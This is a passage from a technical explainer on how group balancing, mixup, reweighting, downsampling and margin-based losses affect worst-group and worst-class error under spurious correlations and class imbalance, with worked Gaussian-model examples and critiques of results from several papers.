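| 1/64 | 18.6% | 0.58% | 0.26% |
| 1/16 | 1.3% | 0.20% | 0.26% |
| 1/4 | 0.26% | 0.26% | 0.26% |

The average error is the same in the first two rows, but the worst-group error differs by a factor of four. At π0 = 1/16 there is a trade-off, since standard training is slightly better on average but worse on the minority groups.

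Balancing and mixup also tie only if the classes are the same size. Balancing over four groups equalises the class sizes, but mixup doesn't change them. If 23.2% of the images showed waterbirds, as in the Waterbirds training set, uniform mixup on these synthetic data would move the boundary towards the waterbirds. The error would be about 0.45% for waterbirds and 0.15% for landbirds. The effect is small here only because the classes are so far apart.

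### Overlapping gaps

Orthogonality is a convenient assumption, and there is no obvious reason for a trained network to satisfy it. Without it, the classifier that ignores the attribute (w·Δa = 0) has τ = −ψ/‖Δa‖². The general formula gives something smaller in size for the two interventions:

- balancing: τ = −ψ/(‖Δa‖² + 4)
- mixup: τ = −ψ/(‖Δa‖² + 4(1 + k))

Balancing and mixup both correct for the overlap, but only partly. Balanced data contain no correlation between class and attribute, but the attribute still shifts the scores within each class. This shift acts as another source of noise, and the classifier that minimizes squared loss keeps some of it because removing it all would increase the noise from other sources. The shortfall is small when the attribute gap is large. Mixup always corrects less than balancing because blending shrinks the variation along the attribute gap.

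To make the overlap matter, let Σ be the identity matrix, with Δy = (3, 0), Δa = (−2, −2) and π0 = 0.05. Suppose the first coordinate measures features typical of waterbirds, such as webbed feet, and water hides some of them. Moving a bird from land to water then lowers this coordinate by 2. Most waterbirds are on water, so most of them look less like waterbirds than they would on land.

Here ‖Δy‖² = 9, ‖Δa‖² = 8 and ψ = −6. For balancing, τ = 6/12 = 0.5 and the weights point along (3, 0) + 0.5 × (−2, −2) = (2, −1). This gives w·Δy = 6 and w·Δa = −2, and the standard deviation of the score is √5. The majority groups have error Φ(−(6 − 2)/(2√5)) = Φ(−0.89) ≈ 18.6%, and the minority groups have error Φ(−(6 + 2)/(2√5)) = Φ(−1.79) ≈ 3.7%. The same steps for the other methods give:

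| Method | τ | Each majority group | Each minority group | Unweighted average of the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.78 | 14.2% | 16.8% | 15.5% |
| Balancing | 0.50 | 18.6% | 3.7% | 11.1% |
| Mixup, uniform λ | 0.375 | 21.5% | 2.0% | 11.7% |
| Ignoring the attribute | 0.75 | 14.4% | 14.4% | 14.4% |

Standard training now has the lowest worst-group error of the three methods, and mixup has the highest. The majority groups are also the worst groups after balancing, because they are harder to tell apart. The means of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land are 2.2 standard deviations apart, while those of the two minority groups are 5.4 apart. Equal weights make the classifier better at separating the easy pair but worse at separating the hard pair. Balancing raises minority accuracy from 83.2% to 96.3%, so a practitioner who judged it by that measure alone would miss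 the rise in worst-group error.

Mixup does worse when it blends examples more thoroughly. As k grows and λ concentrates around 1/2, its τ goes to zero and the majority error rises to 30.9%. When the gaps are orthogonal, however, the choice of k makes no difference at the population level.

The lowest worst-group error a linear classifier can have in this example is 14.4%. Reaching Φ(−‖Δy‖/2) = 6.7% would require a separate threshold for each background. Standard training comes close to 14.4% partly by luck, because the correlation in the data pushes the classifier towards using the background, which here cancels most of the harm done by the overlap.

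The result depends on the direction of the overlap, that is, whether the usual background makes the classes look more alike or less alike. If water made waterbird features more visible, so that Δa = (2, 2), standard training would have a worst-group error of 34.2%. Balancing would still have 18.6% and mixup 21.5%, now on the minority groups, so both would be clear improvements.

A theorem by Yao and colleagues, which doesn't assume orthogonality, ranks selective mixup ahead of standard training. It doesn't contradict the table, because this example doesn't meet its conditions. With uniform λ, one condition requires ‖u‖² + ‖u‖‖Δy‖ to be at most 4/3, but the sum is 10.9 here and about 138 in Welfert and colleagues' data. The theorem therefore applies only to groups that overlap heavily. Another condition limits the angle between u and Δy and excludes exactly orthogonal gaps, so the two theorems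 have no cases in common.

### Choosing the group shares

If equal shares are not always best, the shares themselves become something to choose. *Representation Matters* (2021) made this proposal for machine learning in general, treating the design of the dataset as part of the learning procedure. In the symmetric Gaussian model the best choice has a simple formula. Setting the τ of standard training equal to −ψ/‖Δa‖², the value that ignores the attribute, and solving for the minority share gives

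π0* = ¼(1 + ψ/‖Δa‖²)

With orthogonal gaps, this share is 1/4, which is full balance. In the example where water hides the birds' features, it is ¼(1 − 6/8) = 1/16, and training on data with that minority share, or weighting the data to imitate it, reaches the best possible 14.4%. In the mirrored example it is 7/16, so the two groups that were rare should together make up seven eighths of the data, and equal shares would correct too little.

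The formula gives a share between 0 and 1/2 when |ψ| is less than ‖Δa‖². In that range, ignoring the attribute is also the best a linear classifier can do for its worst group, because any use of the attribute brings one pair of groups closer to the boundary. If |ψ| is larger, the same pair of groups is always the hardest, and the best approach in the model is to train on that pair alone.

The formula requires the gaps and the covariance, which nobody knows exactly for a real network. Group DRO avoids this by responding to the losses instead. Sagawa and colleagues showed that if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped in the parameters), some choice of group weights gives the same model as minimising the worst group's loss. In the example, the classifier at π0 = 1/16 ignores the attribute, so all four groups have the same squared loss. Any other classifier has at least as high an average loss under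 those shares, so its worst group's loss is at least as high too. Minimising the worst-group squared loss therefore also gives 14.4%, without anyone having to calculate the right share.

The equivalence can fail for non-convex losses, such as the loss of a whole neural network. Sagawa and colleagues construct a small example in which group DRO reaches a compromise solution with a worst-group loss of 0.6, but every choice of weights leads to one of two other solutions.

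*Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) combines the two approaches. It fits the model's parameters to a weighted loss, as upweighting does, but chooses the group weights to minimise the worst-group loss. This is meant to reduce overfitting, since there are far fewer group weights than model parameters. With unlimited data and a convex loss, overfitting does not occur, and the method has the same target as group DRO.

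### Unbalanced mixes that match full balance

Pan and colleagues ask whether full balance is the only good choice. In their model, full balance is always an optimal choice because the gaps are orthogonal.

When τ and b maximise accuracy on the training mix, two conditions hold for the images that lie right at the decision boundary. There are as many from the positive class as from the negative class, since otherwise moving the threshold would correct more mistakes than it caused. And τ equals

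(matching − mismatched) / (matching + mismatched)

where the two terms count the boundary images whose attribute matches or doesn't match their class. The classifier therefore relies on the background to the extent that background and class agree among the hardest images.

These conditions imply that an unbalanced mix is exactly as good as full balance if the classes are equally common and the attribute is independent of the class. Suppose the classes are equally common and 80% of waterbirds and 80% of landbirds are on water, so the four groups have shares of 40%, 10%, 40% and 10%. The background carries no information about the class, so the optimal τ and b are both zero and every group has the same accuracy as under full balance. In Pan and colleagues' notation, this happens whenever β = 1/2 and α₊ + α₋ = 1. The same holds under squared loss.

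Many other mixes score nearly as well as full balance. Pan and colleagues evaluated 49 values of each of their three parameters, or 117,649 mixes, with both attributes moderately easy to detect (m₁ = m₂ = 2). As mentioned earlier, a tenth of these mixes had an adjusted accuracy (the unweighted average over the four groups) of at least 0.918, compared with 0.921 for full balance.

This result is weaker for the worst group, because the flat region around full balance is partly a consequence of averaging. A small positive τ in this region helps the majority groups by almost exactly as much as it hurts the minority groups, so the average barely changes. For example, a symmetric mix with a minority share of about 0.18 has τ ≈ 0.1 in the model, an adjusted accuracy of 0.918, and group accuracies of 0.939 and 0.897. Compared with full balance, it loses 0.3 points on average but 2.4 points on the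 worst group. The exact ties described above, however, do not reduce worst-group accuracy.

The earlier example with overlapping gaps shows that the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Balancing has the lowest unweighted average error in that table, at 11.1%, but a higher worst-group error than standard training. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they optimise the average and that there is no general theoretical link to worst-group accuracy yet.

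### A direction for collecting data

Pan and colleagues use a gradient to choose which groups to add when extending an unbalanced dataset. Adjusted accuracy depends on τ and b, which depend on the mix (α₊, α₋, β) through the two boundary conditions. Differentiating those conditions gives two linear equations for how τ and b respond to a small change in the mix. The chain rule then gives the gradient of adjusted accuracy with respect to the mix, which is the direction of change that improves it fastest.

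The obvious alternative to following the gradient is to move straight towards equal shares. In the symmetric model the two directions are the same, so the gradient adds nothing. They differ most when nearly all the data belong to one class, and in some regions where class and attribute are strongly correlated. After ten steps from the same starting mix, the gradient's lead in adjusted accuracy tends to be largest where the directions differ most.

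The gradient and balancing disagree, for example, on the mix with 80% of both classes on water. This mix already has the highest adjusted accuracy possible in the model, so its gradient is zero. Balancing would still add more pictures of birds on land, which would bring no benefit with unlimited data.

Computing the gradient requires the separabilities m₁ and m₂. Pan and colleagues estimate them by training one model in the standard way and measuring its four group accuracies, which give four equations for m₁, m₂, τ and b. These estimates can be inaccurate, so Pan and colleagues also propose using only the sign of each gradient entry. The same derivatives can give a direction for worst-group accuracy, but only while the same group remains the worst, and the direction can change abruptly when another group becomes the worst.

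The direction of fastest improvement also depends on how steps are measured. Pan and colleagues take steps of equal length in α₊, α₋ and β, but equal steps can involve different amounts of data. In one of their starting mixes, the positive class is only 5.9% of the dataset, so changing α₊ by 0.1 shifts about 0.6% of the dataset between groups, while changing β by 0.1 shifts 10%. If every new image costs the same, the steepest direction in their coordinates may not be the cheapest way to improve. A gradient per image collected would be more useful for deciding how to spend a budget, and the same derivatives would be enough to compute it.

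### When the shares matter little

The effect of the shares also depends on how far apart the attribute values are. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) propose that a model is more sensitive to a subgroup's share of the fine-tuning data when the subgroups are more separated in its representations. They prove part of this for last-layer retraining, showing that changing the subgroups' shares cannot change their accuracies much if the two subgroups' representations have nearly the same distribution within each class.

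They measure the difference between distributions by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, this distance equals 2Φ(‖Δa‖/2) − 1, so in the group-Gaussian model their condition depends on the size of the attribute gap. In Welfert and colleagues' example, shrinking ‖Δa‖ from 7.9 to 0.5 reduces the total variation distance from almost 1 to 0.20. With the minority share still at 1/64, the worst-group error of standard training falls from 18.6% to 0.28%, and balancing could lower it only to 0.26%.

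In the model, a large separation between backgrounds can make the optimal classifier sensitive to their shares, but it doesn't always. Sensitivity also depends on whether the change in shares alters the correlation between background and class, and on whether the gaps overlap. For example, if the gaps are orthogonal, the classes are balanced and the share of water backgrounds changes equally in both classes, the optimal classifier stays the same however far apart the backgrounds are. Alloula and colleagues' theorem is therefore more useful for identifying attributes that are safe to leave unbalanced than for identifying those that need balancing.

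## Comparing the interventions when retraining data are limited

With unlimited data, upweighting and downsampling lead to the same classifier. With a finite sample, the fitted weights differ from the optimum by a random error whose size depends on the method. Downsampling should do worse because it uses fewer examples. How much worse depends on the number of dimensions and on whether training penalises large weights.

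### How quickly each method approaches its optimum

Welfert and colleagues bound the squared distance between the fitted parameters and the optimal ones under squared loss. With p dimensions, n examples and n_min examples in each minority group, the bounds are, up to constant factors:

- standard training and upweighting: p/n
- downsampling: p/n_min
- mixup: p·log(n)/n + p/n_min

The downsampling bound is the standard bound applied to the 4n_min examples that remain. The mixup bound comes from Yao and colleagues. Its second term reflects that all the blends draw on the same few minority images.

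These bounds make upweighting look far better than it is. If the minority share is 1/64, then n is 64 times n_min, so p/n_min equals 64p/n, which shrinks at the same rate as p/n but with a larger constant. The upweighting bound also hides a large constant, because a few heavily weighted examples dominate the fit. A common approximation for the effective size of a sample with weights c is (Σc)²/Σc². By this measure, 1,000 upweighted examples have an effective size of about 121, while downsampling keeps about 62 examples. The advantage of upweighting is therefore closer to a factor of two than to 64.

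The paper's simulation on the two-dimensional synthetic data described earlier is consistent with this interpretation. The parameters of every method converged at a similar speed, so the paper suggests that a tighter analysis might be possible. Downsampling had a higher worst-group error than upweighting and mixup only when n was very small.

The p/n rate also relies on the linear model. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022) drops that model and bounds how well any method can do on the hardest distribution in a broad class. When the class proportions change between training and test, the excess error on that distribution is at least 1/(600·n_min^(1/3)), however many majority examples there are. In this worst case, downsampling is as good as any other method, up to constants. In the Gaussian model, majority examples help with the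 minority class because both classes share a covariance. Without such shared structure, more pictures of landbirds may not help a classifier recognize waterbirds.

### Samples only a few times larger than the dimension

The rates apply when the number of dimensions is fixed and the sample grows, but retraining sets are often small relative to the dimension. Even the whole Waterbirds training set has only about 2.3 images per coordinate of a ResNet-50 representation. Stromberg and colleagues therefore let the dimension d and the sample size n grow together, with the dimension ratio δ = d/n fixed between 0 and 1. In this limit, random variation between samples averages out, but the error from fitting many weights to few examples remains, so each method's error approaches a fixed value that depends on δ.

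Their model has two classes and no attributes. It can describe class imbalance but not a spurious correlation, and the measure is worst-class error. The labels are y = ±1, with shares π₊ for the minority class and π₋ for the majority, and

x | y ~ N(yμ, I)

The length of μ is s, so the class means are 2s apart. Setting the covariance to the identity loses no generality as long as training has no penalty on the model's weights, because an unpenalised linear fit makes the same predictions after any invertible change of coordinates. Training multiplies the loss of each minority example by ρ and leaves the loss of each majority example unchanged.

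### Reducing the fit to four equations

The fitted classifier depends on n × d random numbers, one for each coordinate of each example. For 1,000 examples in 200 dimensions, that is 200,000 numbers. The derivation removes them in four steps.

1. The two errors depend on only three properties of the classifier: the length α of the weight vector w, its component γ along μ, and the intercept b. The minority error is Φ(−(γs + b)/α) and the majority error is Φ(−(γs − b)/α).
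2. Each example's margin, uᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b), becomes a variable of its own, with a multiplier vᵢ to enforce the definition. Training is now a minimisation over w, b and u and a maximisation over v. The noise matrix Z appears in a single term, vᵀZw.
3. The convex Gaussian minimax theorem allows the replacement of that term by ‖w‖ g₁·v + ‖v‖ g₂·w, where g₁ and g₂ are random vectors with n and d entries. The 200,000 random numbers become 1,200.
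4. In the new problem, most of the optimisation over directions can be done by hand, and only lengths are left. Sums over examples turn into expectations, and setting the derivatives to zero gives four equations.

The theorem in step 3 relates a hard optimisation problem containing a random matrix to an easier one containing two random vectors. Gordon proved in the 1980s that a number very likely to lie below the easy problem's optimal value is also very likely to lie below the hard problem's. This gives a lower bound, and *The Gaussian Min-Max Theorem in the Presence of Convexity* (Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi, 2014) proves the matching upper bound for problems that are convex in the minimised variables and concave in the maximised ones. So if the easy problem's value settles near some number, the hard problem's value does too. Under further conditions, the lengths of the two solutions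 also agree, which is the kind of information needed for α. *Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions* (2016) applies the theorem to the errors of a wide family of penalised convex fits. A linear last layer with squared or logistic loss meets the convexity condition.

The fourth unknown, after α, γ and b, measures overfitting. Call it κ. (The paper writes λ, which stood for the mixing proportion above.) Take an example and compute the score it would have received if it had not been in the training set. Training on the example moves its score towards a lower loss, and κ controls how far. Under squared loss, with a target margin of 1, the score moves a fixed fraction of the way to the target. Statisticians call this fraction the example's leverage. It is h₊ = κ/(1 + κ) for minority examples and h₋ = κ/(ρ + κ) for majority ones. With r₊ = 1 − γs − b and r₋ = 1 −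 γs + b for the average shortfalls of new examples from the target, the equations are

- π₊h₊ + π₋h₋ = δ
- ρπ₊(1 − h₊)r₊ = π₋(1 − h₋)r₋
- s(π₊h₊r₊ + π₋h₋r₋) = δγ
- π₊h₊²(r₊² + α²) + π₋h₋²(r₋² + α²) = δ(α² − γ²)

The first is the standard least-squares result that the leverages of all the examples add up to the number of fitted weights. The second balances the influence of the two classes on the intercept. The third and fourth determine how much of w points along μ and how much is noise.

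### The weight that equalises the errors

The two classes have equal errors when b = 0. The second equation then requires ρπ₊(1 − h₊) = π₋(1 − h₋), and the definitions of h₊ and h₋ turn this into π₊h₊ = π₋h₋. Each class therefore takes half of the total leverage, so h₊ = δ/(2π₊) and h₋ = δ/(2π₋). Solving for the weight gives the formula of Stromberg and colleagues:

ρ = π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1)·δ/(2π₊ − δ)

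which simplifies to (2π₋ − δ)/(2π₊ − δ). The first term, π₋/π₊, is the usual inverse-frequency weight. The second is a correction for overfitting, and it vanishes when δ = 0 or the classes are balanced.

Leverage explains why the usual weight is too small. Suppose 20% of the examples are in the minority class and δ = 0.2, as with 1,000 examples in 200 dimensions. At the equal-error weight, training closes half of the gap between a minority example's score and its target, but only an eighth of the gap for a majority example. The model therefore fits minority training examples better than it would fit new ones, and they have too little influence on the intercept. Correcting for this raises the weight from 4 to 4 × (7/8)/(1/2) = 7.

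The resulting error on both classes is

Φ(−s²√(1 − δ′)/√(s² + δ′)), with δ′ = δ/(4π₊π₋)

Standard training on balanced data with dimension ratio δ′ has the same error. In the example, δ′ = 0.3125, so training on 1,000 weighted examples gives the same error as training on 640 balanced ones.

The table gives the errors for two settings that differ only in s. Stromberg and colleagues use s = 2 to illustrate the formula, and the classes overlap more at s = 1.

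| Method | Minority error, s = 2 | Majority error, s = 2 | Worst-class error, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 9.4% | 1.7% | 48.1% |
| Upweighting, ρ = 4 | 5.65% | 4.1% | 27.0% |
| Upweighting, ρ = 7 | 5.51% | 5.51% | 23.5% |
| Downsampling | 9.1% | 9.1% | 28.2% |
| Unlimited data, balanced | 2.3% | 2.3% | 15.9% |

At s = 2, the equations of Stromberg and colleagues show that the corrected weight lowers the worst-class error by 0.14 percentage points compared with the usual weight, although they write that it "strongly outperforms" the usual one. The correction also raises the majority-class error by 1.4 points, so the average of the two class errors gets worse. Almost all the benefit of weighting comes from raising the weight from 1 to 4. At s = 1, however, the correction lowers the worst-class error by 3.5 points, which would be worthwhile.

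The paper's proof that the weight is optimal assumes that raising ρ always lowers the minority error and raises the majority error. The authors report that this held in their simulations. It isn't quite true in the example, where the minority error is lowest near ρ = 6.3, but the difference from ρ = 7 is negligible. The violation matters more at larger δ. With δ = 0.3 and s = 2, the formula gives a weight of 13 and an error of 8.4% on both classes, whereas a weight of 4 lowers both errors, to 7.9% on the minority and 5.2% on the majority. Heavy weights make the direction of w depend on fewer examples, and at some point the extra noise raises the error more than the better intercept reduces it.

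Well-separated classes also need less weighting. The paper derives a condition for when the equal-error weight is worse than no weighting at all. With δ = π₊ = 0.2, this happens once s exceeds about 3.6. Both errors are then below 0.2%, so the choice of weight makes little difference.

### Too few minority examples

The formula applies only if δ is below 2π₊, that is, if the minority class has more than d/2 examples. Equal errors require a minority leverage of δ/(2π₊), but leverage cannot exceed 1 because training can do no more than fit an example exactly. With fewer than d/2 minority examples, the majority class has the lower error at every weight.

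Stromberg and colleagues conclude that ρ should then be as large as possible, which again assumes that more weight always helps the minority. With δ = 0.45 and π₊ = 0.2, the advice is right if s = 1, since the equations give a minority error that falls from 37.6% at ρ = 4 to 33.7% in the limit of infinite weight. But if s = 2, the error rises from 11.9% to 13.4%. A practitioner who does not know how far apart the classes are would do better to try several weights on held-out data.

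### Moving the threshold instead

Upweighting a class changes both the intercept and the direction of w, but in this model only the intercept needs to change. Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2026), in *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification*, show why this is true with unlimited data. Changing the class proportions adds the same constant to every example's log-odds, so the examples stay in the same order and only the threshold moves.

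With limited data, weighting also makes the direction noisier, so it can be better to leave the weights alone. Standard training followed by a threshold halfway between the class means has an error of

Φ(−s²√(1 − δ)/√(s² + δ′))

on both classes. The only change from the equal-error formula is that δ replaces δ′ under the first square root, and δ is always smaller when the classes are imbalanced. The error is 4.2% at s = 2 and 21.7% at s = 1, lower than for any of the other methods that use the same data.

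Training scores are a poor guide for choosing the threshold in high dimensions, though. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, find that overfitting distorts the distribution of training scores relative to test scores and reduces test accuracy more for the minority class. (Their δ is n/d, the inverse of the one here.) Held-out examples avoid this distortion, and setting one threshold takes fewer examples than fitting d weights.

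This remedy does not work for spurious correlations. When standard training relies on the background, the direction of w is wrong, and although no threshold can correct it, reweighting the groups can. Stromberg and colleagues note that group weights fit into their framework, but they derive only the class version, so there is no equally simple corrected weight for the four groups of Waterbirds.

### What downsampling costs

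Downsampling keeps 2π₊n examples, so its dimension ratio is δ/(2π₊). In the example, this raises the ratio from 0.2 to 0.5, and the downsampled classifier performs as well as one trained on 400 balanced examples. Equal-error weighting was equivalent to training on 640. In general, the effective sample size under weighting is 2π₋ times that under downsampling, and this factor is always below 2. So even under extreme imbalance, downsampling loses less than half of the effective sample that weighting would give, much as in the rough calculation for four groups.

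A twofold difference in sample size can still change the error substantially. As the ratio of dimensions to examples in the downsampled set approaches 1, the unpenalised fit becomes extremely noisy. At δ = 0.39 and s = 2, downsampling has an error of 39%, compared with 12% for equal-error weighting. Above a ratio of 1, a linear classifier can fit the downsampled set exactly, and this case needs a separate theory.

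A penalty on large weights, which most practical methods include, removes much of this gap. Under a very strong ridge penalty (a penalty on ‖w‖²), the squared-loss weight vector points along the difference between the two class averages, and the noise from fitting the covariance disappears. In the running example with s = 2, downsampling then has an error of 3.0% on both classes. Upweighting with ρ = 4 has an error of 3.3% on the minority and 2.2% on the majority, so downsampling has the lower worst-class error. Upweighting still has the better direction and would reach 2.7% on both classes with the right threshold, but its intercept is wrong because the minority average is noisier than the majority's. These figures overstate the penalty's benefit, because the noise here is equal in all directions and ignoring the covariance does no harm.

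The usual weights can also perform poorly with other losses. *A replica analysis of under-bagging* (Takahashi, 2024) studies logistic loss with a ridge penalty, using the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. When the size of the minority class is fixed, adding majority examples does not improve downsampling, which discards them. It does improve the average of many classifiers trained on different downsampled sets. It also improves weighting with carefully tuned weights, which comes within about 1% of the averaged classifiers. The default inverse-frequency weights perform steadily worse as the majority grows, and they fail badly when the minority class is small. When the classes are noisy, the best weight on the majority can be a tenth of the default. Stromberg and colleagues' correction is in the same direction, but its exact size differs.

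Downsampling and upweighting can also be combined. In *Restoring balance*, Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues (2024) study linear support vector machines, which penalise examples that lie too close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it. They remove some majority examples and duplicate minority examples to match, and this duplication has the same effect as upweighting. They measure performance by the average accuracy over the two classes. Full downsampling was never the best choice in the cases they tried. A mixture of the two methods did best under severe imbalance, and pure duplication did best under milder imbalance. They expect the best mixture to depend on the size of the dataset, the similarity of the classes and the classifier's required margin. Their theory requires only the means and a shared covariance, so the exact Gaussian shape matters less than it might seem.

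None of these fixed-ratio analyses covers mixup, for which the looser bound above is still the main guide.

When whole networks are trained in small random batches, the choice between class weights and downsampling also depends on training stability. Garg and colleagues use class weights on Waterbirds, where downsampling would leave on the order of 100 examples in each subset their method trains on. They downsample on CelebA because even the rarest subset is large enough and very large weights made training unstable. An and colleagues' result on the variance of weighted gradient steps predicts this kind of instability.

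## Classifiers that fit every training example

The limited-data formulas above use squared loss and a dimension ratio δ below 1. Logistic loss behaves differently on separable data because it has no minimum there. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, note that large Gaussian datasets with two imbalanced classes become separable above a critical dimension ratio of at most 1/2. With ResNet-50 representations, the ratio is 0.43 for the full Waterbirds training set and 9.1 for the 224 images that remain after downsampling. Separable data are therefore common in last-layer retraining, and upweighting has little effect on them if training continues long enough.

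### Why the weights stop mattering

Suppose a unit vector w classifies every training example correctly. With labels of ±1 and no intercept, each example has a positive margin mᵢ = yᵢ w·xᵢ, its distance from the boundary. If we multiply w by a large number R, the weighted logistic loss is

Σ cᵢ log(1 + exp(−R mᵢ)) ≈ Σ cᵢ exp(−R mᵢ)

Each term cᵢ exp(−Rmᵢ) shrinks as the weight vector's length R grows, so training keeps lengthening the vector. The term also equals exp(−R(mᵢ − ln(cᵢ)/R)), so weighting an example by cᵢ has the same effect as reducing its margin by ln(cᵢ)/R. In the full Waterbirds training set, upweighting makes one waterbird on land count as much as about 62 landbirds on land. Since ln 62 is about 4.1, this is equivalent to a margin difference of 0.41 when R = 10 but only 0.004 when R = 1,000.

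When R is large, the examples with the smallest margin dominate the sum. The best direction then maximizes the smallest margin, which defines the maximum-margin classifier, also known as the hard-margin support vector machine. Sagawa and colleagues point out that standard training and upweighting both converge to this classifier, whether the penalty shrinks to zero or gradient descent runs without one.

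Convergence is slow. The gradient shrinks exponentially as R grows, so R increases only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Stopping early or penalising large weights keeps R finite and preserves some of the effect of upweighting. Sagawa and colleagues found that stronger penalties improved the worst-group error of large upweighted models.

With squared loss, example weights still affect the classifier on separable data when δ is below 1, because the model cannot match every target exactly. When δ is above 1, the model generally can match every target, and gradient descent from zero then finds the shortest parameter vector that does so, regardless of the example weights.

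### How large models memorise the minority

Many boundaries can separate the same training data, and the maximum-margin rule often picks one that relies on the attribute. Sagawa and colleagues explain why with a simplified version of their simulations. Each example has one core feature centred on its class y, one spurious feature centred on its attribute a, and N noise features:

- core: N(y, σ_core²)
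- spurious: N(a, σ_spu²)
- noise: N coordinates, each N(0, σ_noise²/N)

When N is large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost at right angles. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to w therefore memorises that example, raising its margin while hardly affecting any other prediction. Raising one margin by h in this way adds h²/σ_noise² to the squared length of w.

The maximum-margin classifier points in the same direction as the shortest weight vector w that gives every example a margin of at least 1, so it relies on whichever features require the least memorisation. If the spurious feature has little noise, a model that uses it has to memorise only the minority examples, while a model that uses a noisy core feature has to memorise examples from every group.

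The costs are easy to compare when σ_core = 1, σ_spu = 0 and memorisation accounts for almost all of the length of w. Suppose the two minority groups together make up 10% of the data. In units of 1/σ_noise², the memorisation cost per training example is then at least 0.46 with the core feature alone, 0.36 with the spurious feature alone, and 0.22 with the best combination of the two. Minimising this cost for different group sizes gives the following errors:

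| Both minority groups together | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 58% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 39% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

The second row is close to the original simulations, where the minority groups made up 10% of the data and the worst-group error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. The signals are also similar, because averaging the 100 core coordinates in those simulations gives a feature with σ_core = 1, and averaging the spurious ones gives σ_spu = 0.1.

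Sagawa and colleagues prove that, with enough noise features, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, whereas upweighted logistic regression without noise features can stay below 1/4. The proof requires at least 100 minority examples and at least 2,000 majority examples per minority example, so it applies only to datasets of more than 200,000 examples in which very few break the correlation. The calculation above suggests that the problem starts at much milder imbalances.

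Downsampling produces the case in the last row of the table, where neither value of the attribute predicts the class. On CelebA, the smallest network trained with upweighting had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit all the training data exceeded 60%. Balance mattered more than the amount of data, since a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the photographs had a worst-group error of 15.1% and about the same average error as the small network.

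*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between test loss and the strength of the learned spurious correlation under standard training. This implies that some reliance on the attribute can lower the test loss when the test data resemble the training data.

### Why discarding data helps

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) gives a geometric explanation that does not involve memorisation. In one dimension, the maximum-margin boundary lies midway between the two closest examples from opposite classes. A larger sample usually contains examples further from the class mean, so the larger class extends further towards the smaller one and shifts the boundary in that direction.

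We can measure how far a sample of n draws reaches by U(n), the value that one draw in n exceeds on average. For a standard Gaussian, U(n) = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/n), which is 3.72 for 10,000 examples and 2.33 for 100. Suppose the majority class has 10,000 examples centred on −4, the minority class has 100 centred on +4, and both have standard deviation 1. The majority then reaches up to about −4 + 3.72 = −0.28, and the minority reaches down to about 4 − 2.33 = 1.67. The boundary lies halfway between these points, at 0.70, although the best place for it is 0.

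This shift of 0.70 standard deviations raises the minority error 15-fold, from 0.003% to 0.05%. In one dimension, the error has to stay tiny because samples of these sizes are usually separable only if the class means are more than about six standard deviations apart.

With downsampling to 100 examples per class, on average the two classes extend equally far towards each other and the boundary is centred. Its position still varies by about 0.3 standard deviations between samples, because it depends on only two examples. Collecting more data at the same 100:1 ratio doesn't centre the boundary, which is still shifted by 0.52 standard deviations with a million examples in one class and 10,000 in the other.

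The result depends on the tails of the distribution. A uniform distribution has a hard edge, and both samples come close to it. With samples of 10,000 and 100 examples, the shift is about 0.02 standard deviations, and it approaches zero as the samples grow. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that downsampling has no reliable advantage in this case and is sometimes worse. With the heavier tails of a double-exponential distribution, the shift would be about 1.6 standard deviations and would not shrink if both samples grew by the same factor. The benefit of discarding data in this argument therefore depends on the tails of the assumed Gaussian distribution and can't be predicted from means and covariances alone.

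When the groups are imbalanced but the classes are not, the boundary tilts instead of shifting. Chaudhuri and colleagues show that if the majority groups reach far enough beyond the minority groups, the boundary approaches the one training would find with no minority examples. The difference in reach must exceed the attribute gap. With 10,000 and 100 examples, that gap can be at most about 1.4 standard deviations, so the theorem covers only weak attributes, which tilt the boundary slightly. For strong attributes, the memorisation argument is more informative.

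As a check on real data, Chaudhuri and colleagues reduced ResNet-50 representations to four dimensions and refit the last layer. Downsampling raised worst-group accuracy from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. They also plotted the main features and found that the groups did not look uniform. The accuracy gains are fairly weak evidence that tails matter, because balancing the groups can produce the same gains even if extreme examples have no effect.

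### Losses that change the margins

Discarding data is wasteful, so several researchers have looked for a loss that still favours the minority when the data are separable. Kini and colleagues propose the vector-scaling loss, which for two classes is

ω log(1 + exp(ι − k y f(x)))

Here f(x) is the classifier's score, and each class or group has its own weight ω, additive term ι and multiplier k. (The paper writes Δ for the multiplier.) For a long weight vector, the loss of an example with margin m is approximately

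exp(−R(k m − (ln ω + ι)/R))

The weight and the additive term disappear as R grows, but the multiplier remains. Training then maximises the smallest product of multiplier and margin, k m, so a group with a smaller multiplier gets a larger margin. Kini and colleagues prove that the result is a cost-sensitive support vector machine, in which the minority margin is r = k_majority/k_minority times the majority margin.

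In the one-dimensional example, a margin ratio of about 6 puts the boundary at 0, with a minority margin of 1.67 and a majority margin of 0.28. If the class means were at ±3.5 instead, the data would usually still be separable, but the furthest majority example would lie at about 0.22, so no margin ratio could put a separating boundary at 0. Downsampling would usually avoid this problem by discarding that example.

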